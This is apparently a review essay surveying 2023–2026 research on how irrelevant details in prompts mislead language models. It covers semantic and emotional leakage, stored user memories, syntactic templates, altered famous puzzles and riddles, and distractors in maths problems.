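Larger models seem more prone to copying a meaningless token. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. A random token in the prompt raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2, where the logit rose by 1.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.91 in the 13-billion one.

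False statements showed the opposite trend. In a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is", the statement raised the logit of "Munich" by 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras model but only 2.30 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues found the same two trends in the Pythia family. They suggest that larger models are better at copying patterns and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they have learned. In their view, only the copying matters for a random token. This is plausible, but they did not look inside the models to check.

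Liu and Chu's results for whole sentences only partly agree with those of Kukreja and colleagues. In four model families with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models were less likely to repeat true statements and opinions but slightly more likely to repeat false statements. However, Liu and Chu average over every token in the sentence, including phrases such as "is part of", while Kukreja and colleagues measure only the false answer. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

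### The right kind of answer from the wrong cue

An irrelevant context can also produce a wrong answer that is not in the prompt. In *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the prompt "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was" led Llama-3 to answer "Japanese" instead of "French". Cheng and colleagues propose that the model uses the question to determine the type of answer, here a language, and the context to choose a specific answer of that type, here Japanese because Honda is a Japanese company.

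Researchers combined about 27,600 factual questions with thousands of unrelated statements to make 106 million prompts. The statements changed 38.3% of the answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, but its accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Most of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another, or corrected wrong answers and so offset right answers that became wrong. A few of the answers the model was misled into giving were right by luck.

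To check the explanation, the researchers examined 500 answers that were among the model's top three with the context but not among its top ten without it. They judged that 71% belonged to the right class and used an identifiable detail from the context. The researchers chose only answers that the context had made much more likely, and not all of them ranked first, so the 71% does not apply to every changed answer. In about a quarter of all the prompts, the context had moved the top answer up from outside the top ten.

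The model's internal states are consistent with this explanation. Cheng and colleagues converted the state at the last token into next-token scores after each of Llama-3's 32 layers. In the language example, the word "languages" scored higher in the earlier layers, and specific languages scored higher later. Answers based on the question competed with answers based on the context mainly between layers 17 and 24. The researchers then took 1,000 prompts where the model had answered from the context and stopped the last token from attending to the context in layers 17 and 24 only. The model switched to an answer based on the question in 465 of them.

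Niu and colleagues found the same kind of error when they gave Llama-3.1-8B the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Moscow" was the fourth most likely token, but "Berlin", which was not in the prompt, was second. Ablating the entrainment heads pushed "Moscow" down to 68th and "Berlin" down to 53rd. Some of these heads must therefore pass on information about Germany as well as copy words, so ablating them does not isolate the effect of repetition.

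Llama-3-70B made these class-based errors almost as often as the 8-billion-parameter model, ranking an answer from the context first in about 24% of prompts, compared with 25%. But Cheng and colleagues tested only base models, and Liu and Chu's results suggest that instruction-tuned models would make fewer such errors.

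## Unrelated topics leaking from the prompt into generated text

The prompts in the last experiments asked for facts. When a prompt has no right answer, an irrelevant detail can influence the output more easily. GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves", although nothing in the prompt indicates what the man eats. Gonen and colleagues call this semantic leakage, where the meaning of an unrelated word in the prompt unduly influences the generated text.

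They found leaks from tastes, jobs, names and even figures of speech:

| Prompt, in short | Model | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A man is a doctor. His favourite song is | GPT-4o | "Stayin' Alive" |
| A man is named Cedar. His friend lives in | Llama-2-70B-chat | a treehouse |
| A man watched a polka concert. For dinner he had | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | pierogies and sauerkraut |
| A woman got cold feet before speaking. The next day she hurt her | GPT-4o | ankle |
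| A woman gave a project the green light. The colour of an envelope the next day was | GPT-3.5 | bright green |

The last two prompts contain idioms. A woman with cold feet is nervous, and the first sentence isn't about her actual feet. So a word can leak a meaning it doesn't have in the prompt.

### Leak-Rate

To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts and matched each with a control prompt without the cue. The control for the koala prompt is "His favorite food is". Some controls keep more of the original. For example, one prompt mentions a field trip to the zoo and is to be completed with the print on a shirt, and its control omits only the zoo.

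The researchers compared the two outputs using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each pair of prompts, they computed how similar each output was to the cue, here "koalas". The pair scores 1 if the test prompt's output is closer to the cue, 0 if the control's output is closer, and ½ if they tie. Leak-Rate is the average score, written as a percentage.

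Suppose that in 10 pairs, 7 outputs move towards the cue, 1 ties and 2 move away. The Leak-Rate is (7 + 0.5)/10, or 75%. If the cue had no effect, outputs would move towards it as often as away from it, and the Leak-Rate would be about 50%.

Leak-Rate counts the direction of each shift and ignores its size. If "salad" were slightly closer to "koalas" than "pizza" is, a change from pizza to salad would count as much as a change to eucalyptus leaves. If a share *s* of the pairs leak and the rest split evenly, the Leak-Rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so a Leak-Rate of 75% would mean that only half of the pairs leak. Some of the apparent leakage may also be plain repetition. Llama-2-7B-chat, given a man named John who likes tigers, wrote that John's father works as "a tiger in a zoo".

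### Results for 13 models

The 13 models were three GPT models and ten from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran the prompts at four temperatures, ten times each where possible, and scored the outputs with three embedding methods. These are some of the average Leak-Rates:

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3% | 68.6% | 85.5% |
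| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 69.6% | 65.9% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 78.1% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 71.6% | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 76.3% | 71.2% | 77.3% |

All 13 models scored well above 50% with every method, but the measured size of the effect varied by method. By the formula above, GPT-4o's three scores would correspond to leakage in about 54%, 41% and 70% of the pairs.

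The instruction-tuned Llama models scored higher than their base versions in all 15 comparisons (five pairs of models, three methods), although the BERTScore difference for Llama-2-13B was not significant. Gonen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that leaking answers look more specific and informative, and that fine-tuning may reward this. In the earlier experiments with irrelevant statements, instruction-tuned models were harder to distract than base models, but those prompts asked for facts. Fine-tuning could well make a model better at answering questions and also more likely to use a stray detail when a prompt has no correct answer.

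Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, and at zero the program always picks the most likely token. The Llama models mostly leaked more at lower temperatures, and most of all at zero, so random sampling does not explain their leaks. The leaking continuation is often the one that has the highest probability. The GPT models showed no clear trend.

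### Human judges, other languages and longer texts

Two native English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study judged 109 pairs of outputs from each of two models. For each pair, they saw a cue and chose the text more closely related to it, or neither. By their judgements, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B had a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, a little below the automatic scores. The judges agreed fairly well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68) but less well with BERTScore (0.39). The automatic methods are therefore better at showing that a model leaks than at identifying which outputs leak.

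Gonen and colleagues also translated the prompts into Chinese and Hebrew, and made mixed prompts that start in one of these languages and end in English. Human judges gave GPT-4o Leak-Rates of 70.6–78.4% in these four settings. With a mixed prompt, GPT-4o still wrote "eucalyptus leaves" when the sentence about koalas was in Hebrew, so the association must depend on meaning and not just on which English words tend to occur together. The automatic scores are much less reliable outside English. For GPT-4o's Chinese outputs, the Leak-Rate was 48.9% with SentenceBERT, which would mean no leakage, and 80.8% with OpenAI's embeddings.

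Leakage also occurs in longer texts. GPT-4o's story about a child named Coral takes place in a seaside town, with shells, crabs and dolphins. Across 23 such names, the three methods gave Leak-Rates of 78.7%, 60.9% and 76.1%, even after the researchers removed the name from the stories. When a user wanted a recipe for a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes. For a white pan, it suggested chicken Alfredo and said that white pans are ideal for creamy dishes.

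### Leaking emotion

An irrelevant sentence can also change the tone of what a model writes next. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this expression leakage. They put a positive, neutral or negative sentence before each of 60 unfinished sentences, such as "The painting reveals". After "She received an angry phone call", Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote that the painting reveals "a dark secret about her husband's past". After a sentence about a woman checking her watch, it wrote that the painting reveals only a faint message. The researchers also built a set of 600 prompts automatically from web text.

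A classifier trained on tweets estimated the probability that each output was positive, neutral or negative. A prompt counted as leaking if adding a sentence raised the estimated probability of that sentence's emotion in the output. In 12 Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, 65–77% of the handwritten prompts and 61–82% of the automatic ones leaked. Negative sentences had more effect than positive ones, especially in base models.

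The 50% that Köprü and colleagues treat as no leakage is a doubtful baseline. The classifier divides its probability among three classes, so an added sentence that only makes the output less neutral can raise the probabilities of both "positive" and "negative". This would count as leakage whichever emotion the sentence expressed. Comparing outputs after positive sentences directly with outputs after negative ones would avoid this problem.

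Larger models often leaked less emotion. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, the leak rate on the handwritten prompts fell from 73% at one billion parameters to 65% at eight billion, but in the base models it stayed at 73–75%. Instruction tuning lowered the rate in two of the three Llama models on the handwritten set but raised it in all three on the automatic set.

On the same prompts, semantic leakage fell from 83% to 69% as the Llama base models grew. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) had instead found that smaller models leaked less overall among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though some medium-sized models leaked more than larger ones. Smilga used a different model family and prompts about colours, and either could explain the disagreement.

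Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made almost no difference. Averaged over the six instruction-tuned models, expression leakage went from 70.3% to 69.7% on the handwritten prompts and from 74.0% to 76.7% on the automatic ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 65% to 60% on the handwritten prompts but rose from 66% to 70% on the automatic ones. These models are small, and larger ones may follow such an instruction better.

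### Could the link be a sensible guess?

People usually mention a detail for a reason, so someone who reads "He likes yellow. He works as a" may look for a job related to yellow and reasonably guess "school bus driver".

Leak-Rate can't show whether this objection is right, because it compares a model's output with and without the cue. Gonen and colleagues did not measure how often people would write something related to the cue, so their results show that the cue influences the output but not that this influence is undue.

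The objection is convincing for the stories. Writers often choose names to suit their characters, so someone who asks for a story about a child named Coral may well want the sea in it. The objection also explains much of the expression leakage, because neighbouring sentences in a story tend to share a mood. Few writers would follow an angry phone call with a painting of a sunny meadow. The yellow example is borderline. "School bus driver" is a plausible continuation when a writer has chosen to mention the colour, but it is a poor estimate of a real man's job.

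The objection fits other examples badly. A reader who thinks the koalas matter might guess that the man is a vegetarian or an Australian, but liking koalas doesn't suggest that he eats eucalyptus leaves as they do. The obvious reason to mention the woman's cold feet is that she was nervous, which has no bearing on her ankle.

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether a detail about one person leaks into text about another. They wrote 246 prompts in three versions. In the first, "he" likes koalas and the model has to name "his" favourite food. The second replaces the pronouns with one man's name, and the third uses a different man's name in each sentence ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). In all nine models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Leak-Rate stayed well above 50% in the third version. Four of the nine leaked more when the two sentences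 were about different people.

This result rules out the objection that the models are just building up a picture of one person. It doesn't rule out the broader objection that a reader could suppose Henry and Michael were mentioned together for a reason, perhaps because they have similar tastes.

A second experiment in the same paper challenges the broader version more strongly. The researchers asked for the likely gender of "someone" who had either shopped at a cosmetics store or merely walked past one. They did the same with other shops, jobs, sports and interests, 124 in all, that people associate with women or men. Shopping at a cosmetics store is some evidence of a person's gender, while walking past one is almost none. Yet on average, the incidental mentions shifted the answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as the direct ones did. Incidental mentions of things associated with women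 raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

The next-token probabilities of four base models show the same pattern. Direct mentions multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2, and incidental mentions by about 1.9. The prompt gives almost no evidence that a passer-by is female, though someone who treats it as a riddle might give that answer. A few of the incidental sentences carry some information about gender. In one, for example, the person sees an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers choose whom to target.

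### Secret words in newer models

If a prompt explicitly forbids any hint of a word, a reader has no reason to build on that word. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested such prompts on seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It is the closest thing to a replication on models from 2026, although it uses different prompts and a different measure.

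Each model got a secret word, an instruction not to mention or hint at it, and a request for a short story. The same model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. In another condition, the instruction was to avoid any theme or image connected with the word.

| Model | Right choices, "don't reveal" | Right choices, "avoid all associations" |
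|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The stories never contained the secret word, but they often reflected its meaning. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and its bow. Opus 4.6 guessed the exact word for 14 of its own 30 stories, with up to 20 guesses per story.

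A score far below 50% also reveals the secret, because reversing the guesser's choices would make most of them correct. When Opus 4.6 had to avoid everything connected with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes furniture and drives too fast. The story seems so unlike patience that the guesser picks the other option. For GPT-5.4, reversing the choices would raise the score from 8.8% to 91.2%.

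*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept rarely named it, but their text was still closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it.

Holtzman and West also tried the prompt with only "Your word is 'violin'" and no request for secrecy. Four of the five models in their main analysis scored 97–100% on this version, but most people would read it as an invitation to write about violins. The conditions that forbid a hint are better evidence against the relevance objection, but they can't show how much a word mentioned in passing would affect a story, because an instruction about a word also makes it prominent.

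The secret words did not leak into short jokes at all. The models mostly told stock jokes, and Opus 4.6 told the same one about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. The words leaked clearly into five-paragraph essays only with Llama 4, although the essays were almost as long as the stories. A cue can influence any of the many free choices in a story, such as the setting or the main character's problem, but it can change little when a stock response or fixed format already determines the output.

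### Human and model word associations

People make such connections too. Gonen and colleagues note that a word changes how people react to related words that follow it. If models had the same associations as people, a reader might at least expect the topics that leak.

In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) asked three language models for three associations with each of 40 emotional Slovene words, such as those for "freedom" and "pain", and compared them with people's answers in a large survey. The overlap was 14% for GaMS, a model specialised in Slovene, 18% for Llama 3.3 and 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even between people, the overlap typically stays below 40%.

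The human answers were much more varied and included rhymes, film references and private jokes. One person responded to "death" with "why are bananas yellow". The models mostly responded with closely related words.

The models also tended to exaggerate the cue word's emotional tone. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), associations with negative words averaged 0.37 for people and 0.25–0.29 for the models. For positive words, Llama and Claude averaged 0.78, compared with 0.73 for people, while GaMS scored slightly lower than people. One reason may be that people often answer with an opposite, such as "life" for "death", which the models almost never did.

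Forty words are too few for firm conclusions, but the exaggeration fits the finding that an emotional sentence makes the text after it more similar in tone. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier comparisons similarly: models overlap meaningfully with people but also differ systematically.

Even a perfect match would not answer the relevance objection, because naming an association is a different task from completing a sentence. Someone who hears "koala" may well think of eucalyptus and still not give it as a man's favourite food. A better test would measure people's Leak-Rate when they complete the same 109 prompts.

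### Stored facts about a user

Leakage has practical consequences for assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which store facts about a user and reuse them in later conversations. Many of these systems add every stored fact to every prompt, so the assumption that a detail is there for a reason often fails. For example, when someone asks about a rash, the prompt may also include a divorce they mentioned months ago in an unrelated conversation.

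*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions where facts from other parts of the user's life should not affect the answer. Each question came with 4 to 16 stored facts, and another language model judged whether they had affected the answer. The median failure rate was 53%. It was 97% on another 200 questions, where a stored belief might lead a model to agree with the user instead of answering objectively. Neither figure measures how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of facts and questions that made models fail.

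*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) compares models with and without memory. One part of the test has 318 questions unrelated to the user's interests, and a high score means the answers contain few unnecessary personal references. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple system that looks up stored facts, and between 38.0 and 48.2 with three more elaborate memory systems. The differences between the memory systems are more informative than the score without memory, because those systems all used the same model, while a model without memory has no stored personal facts to bring up.

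The lookup was partly at fault because it returned facts even when none was relevant. The models then gave each token of those facts, on average, more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. This is consistent with the facts causing the bad answers, but does not prove it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also found widespread over-personalisation, and attributes it to irrelevant memories pulling answers away from what the user wants.

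Sorting the facts under headings such as "health" and "employment" helps a little. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model did the sorting and added new headings where needed. In seven models, this cut the failures on PersistBench's unrelated questions by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%. The models also used relevant facts slightly more often.

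Filtering out facts whose embeddings were not similar enough to the question's had a much larger effect, reducing the failure rate to 24.4%. But it also raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful facts from 23.3% to 71.3%. A fact can be relevant to a question without resembling it, such as a user's diabetes when the question is about a birthday cake.

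## Question form and irrelevant details as cues

When a question has one right answer, researchers can count how often an irrelevant cue leads a model to a wrong one. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt's grammar, not just its words, can act as a cue. In their main example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same parts of speech in the same order.

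### Grammar as a cue to the subject

A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech, such as an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. A domain is the subject area of a question, such as geography or cooking. If a template is much more common in geography questions than in the rest of the training data, a model may learn to give a geographical answer whenever the template appears, even if the question is about food in Paris.

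To test for this, Shaib and colleagues write each question in five ways:

| Variant | Example | Same grammar? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

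A model that relies on meaning should output "France" for the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions but not for the other two. A model that relies on grammar should output "France" for all four versions that share the template, and do worse when the same fact appears in a template from another domain. A model that has only memorised the association between Paris and France should output "France" whatever the version or template.

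The researchers then built a training set in which they controlled the link between grammar and domain. It had 21,606 examples, with facts about 10,225 subjects taken from a database derived from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these examples and measured how often each model gave the expected answer. These are the scores of the smallest and largest instruction-tuned models:

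| Variant | 1B, own template | 1B, other domain's template | 13B, own template | 13B, other domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another domain. The larger model did much better on paraphrases in the fact's own domain, but size did not help with templates from other domains. The nonsense question about Paris is not typical, because the 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer to only 13% of disfluent prompts. Grammar alone was rarely enough to trigger that answer.

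The drop could also be a reasonable response to the training data. The researchers made every training sentence vague so that its wording would not reveal the domain. A place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, and a work "evidently shares an established relationship with" its genre. Apart from the subject, only the template indicated which kind of fact should follow, so it was a useful cue for prediction. The experiment shows that models readily learn to associate a template with a kind of fact, but it does not show that this association would override a question that plainly asks for a country. The antonym scores are better evidence that meaning had too little effect on the models' output, because those sentences meant roughly the opposite of the originals and the models completed them in the same way.

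### Grammar in GPT-4o and other existing models

Real training data can contain similar patterns. FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data, has a fixed set of question templates for each task. Shaib and colleagues used it to test four existing models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets. They could not check which templates a model had seen with which examples, so they used the model's answers as a guide. They counted an exact template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it did not.

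In the tweet task with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36 and GPT-4o-mini from 1.00 to 0.44, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. On a natural language inference task, Llama-4-Maverick's score again changed little (0.84 to 0.81), which the paper attributes to memorised content.

The sorting method produces some of this gap by itself, because a model that fails with one wording will often fail again when a few words are changed to synonyms, whatever the reason for the failure. Paraphrases also change many individual answers to factual questions, so the scores show that these models are sensitive to wording but not that grammar is the cause. GPT-4o's results on the inference task fit the theory poorly, because it did better in-domain with antonyms (0.89) than with synonyms (0.44).

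Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on it. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They report that this reliance on grammar can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

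### Famous puzzles with one changed condition

When a text appears many times in the training data, the whole text can become a cue. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof takes some thought. But if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves them all maroon.

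Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 famous puzzles trivial in this way. For 64 of them with short answers, they also wrote a version that keeps the easy logic but changes the setting. In the chameleon puzzle, the chameleons become football fans who switch teams. Here are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

| Model | Famous (97) | Made easy (97) | Famous (64) | Made easy (64) | Made easy, new setting (64) |
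|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions, and all nine tested on the smaller set improved when the setting changed. So the models could solve some of these problems but failed them when the wording resembled the famous puzzle. With the new setting, GPT-4o solved about 12 more of the 64 problems. o3 solved only about three more, which could easily be chance.

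The two sets of scores are inconsistent. OpenAI's o3 got 12 of the 97 famous puzzles wrong, but 17 of the 64 that were supposedly among them, so the researchers must have marked the answers differently or run the model again. Scores can therefore be compared only within each set. In the smaller set, o3 did no worse on the easy versions than on the famous ones.

The written solutions show more directly where the errors came from. Human annotators found that 76 of GPT-4o's answers to the 97 easy puzzles wrongly brought in material from the famous version. In 31 of these, GPT-4o gave nearly the whole original solution and got the answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same in 20 cases. The borrowed material did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the difficult proof and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could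 just pair up.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. By human marking, o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%, although the paper describes accuracy on the unmodified puzzles as near-perfect. GPT-4o failed 48 variants that o3 solved, while o3 failed only three that GPT-4o solved. Reasoning may explain much of this difference, but o3 is also a newer model.

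### Riddles without a trick

Newer models have the same problem, at least when they answer without reasoning first. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so the calendar alone explains his departure day.

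Nine models answered each question ten times. They got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions, and 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions came from answering as if there were a trick. Every model, including GPT-5.4, did worse on the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. None of the models used their reasoning mode, so the experiment does not show how often they would fail with reasoning turned on.

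The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model could recite a riddle, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high as when it could not, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high. This is good evidence that the remembered riddle causes many of the errors, because a model that was merely bad at literal questions would not do worse on exactly those whose originals it remembered.

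A puzzle's presence on the internet may not be enough to produce the effect. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, including the original one. Three small open models chose the original solution about as often as the paper forecast without giving that solution any special weight. The differences were within 0.6 percentage points, with uncertainty of about 5 or 6 points either way. But nobody knows whether the models had seen these puzzles in training, so they may have had no memory of the original solutions.

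### Are the altered questions fair?

A changed puzzle can have more than one defensible answer, so some apparent errors are faults in the test. In one item from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a dog crosses a river on a hot and rainy day without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The intended answer is presumably the bald dog, but a reader could reasonably reject both.

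Some of the altered riddles have a similar weakness. In one, a boat is full of people, there is "more than a single person on board", and the model has to explain how this is possible. The situation is ordinary, but people seldom ask how something ordinary is possible, so a reader might well suspect a pun on "single". This resembles the objection that details in a prompt are usually there for a reason.

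Fascendini and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by marking the answers twice, once accepting only the intended answer and once accepting any answer that made logical sense. The models did worse on the altered riddles under both standards, and the figures above use the more permissive one.

They also tested 100 people, who got 80.5% of the altered riddles right, so people can answer most of these questions. The comparison with models is not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had evidently memorised many of them. Each person also saw three riddles and three altered versions together, which might have suggested that not every question had a trick. People who knew the original by heart and saw only the altered version might make the same mistake as the models.

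The football fans are a better control, because an ambiguity in the logic would affect both settings. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem in another way, by using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. When the researchers swapped the two roles and said so in the puzzle, the models made many mistakes, although the new puzzle was valid and had a clear answer. So although ambiguous items make the reported error rates too high, they can't account for the whole effect.

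A familiar phrase can also mislead a model in an ordinary riddle. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) contains a Swahili riddle from Kenya that asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway, and several models answered with the railway itself. On the whole test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 79.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 76.3%. Web search lowered GPT-5.5's score by 11.8 points, and *CulturalRiddles* suggests that search may strengthen familiar keyword associations. This explanation is a guess from a single riddle, and most of the errors may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the cultures.

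### Irrelevant details in maths problems

School maths problems usually have a clear answer, so they avoid much of the dispute over ambiguity. In a typical GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. If someone adds that two of the eggs are slightly smaller, the answer is still $18, but a model that subtracts those two eggs gets $14. Most numbers in textbook problems are needed for the answer, so a model can learn to use every number it finds.

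In 2023, the test set GSM-IC added irrelevant text to GSM8K problems. In 2024, GSM-NoOp added clauses that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) reports that some models' accuracy dropped by up to 65%. The GSM-NoOp paper concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Qu and Gomes argue for a narrower diagnosis, based on a study of Llama-3.3-70B. They trained simple classifiers to read information from the model's internal state at each of its 80 layers, just before the final answer. In the early layers, the classifiers could detect names and objects from the story, such as "Janet" and "ducks". From layer 22 on they could not, though they could still tell which arithmetic operations the problem involved. The numbers appeared at layer 40, and the answer formed between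 that layer and the last.

Many different formulas give the same answer, so no classifier could show when the model selects which operations to carry out. The researchers instead paired problems where one needed an extra operation, and copied the model's internal states from the simpler problem into the longer one. Copying the states for the whole question before layer 22 made the model treat the longer problem like the simpler one. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to about a fifth, which suggests that the model had already used the question to select its operations.

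The irrelevant clauses caused errors at this planning stage. GSM-NoOp was never released, so Qu and Gomes wrote their own version, along with less distracting control clauses with the same length and numbers. They found a small group of attention heads that attended to the irrelevant clause. Some of these heads made the wrong plan more likely, and others made it less likely. Strengthening the latter fixed about half of the failures.

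The model evidently also needs these heads to work out what to do with the relevant parts of a problem. When the researchers switched off either kind on problems the model normally solves, accuracy collapsed. This fits the view that Llama plans its calculation, but that a clause that looks like part of the problem can corrupt the plan.

Irrelevant details mislead reasoning models less than ordinary models, but still reduce their scores. In *DAGGER* (2026), which uses maths problems in Bangla, reasoning models' scores fell by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points when the problems contained distractors. Scores fell by up to 40.7 points for ordinary models that wrote out their steps after seeing five worked examples, but the reasoning models used about 5.2 times as many tokens. Extra quantities belonging to someone or something related to the main subject caused the most errors. *BanglaMATH* (2025)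 found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also got worse as the number of irrelevant details grew. Both papers use a language with much less training text than English, which may make the models easier to mislead.

### When longer reasoning makes it worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found tasks where more reasoning makes models worse at ignoring irrelevant details. In one task, the prompt says that you have two things, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains one to five irrelevant mathematical statements, for example about probabilities.

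Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. Its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when it was allowed to reason at length, and to about 80% when the distractors were pieces of code. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the version with mathematical statements, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

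In one experiment, the researchers set a budget for the model's reasoning. In the other, they let the model answer each question five times and compared its shortest answers with its longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such drop when the researchers set the budget. The second experiment doesn't establish that longer reasoning caused the errors, because confusion may also make a model write more. The results for Claude Opus 4 are more convincing, since its accuracy fell in both experiments.

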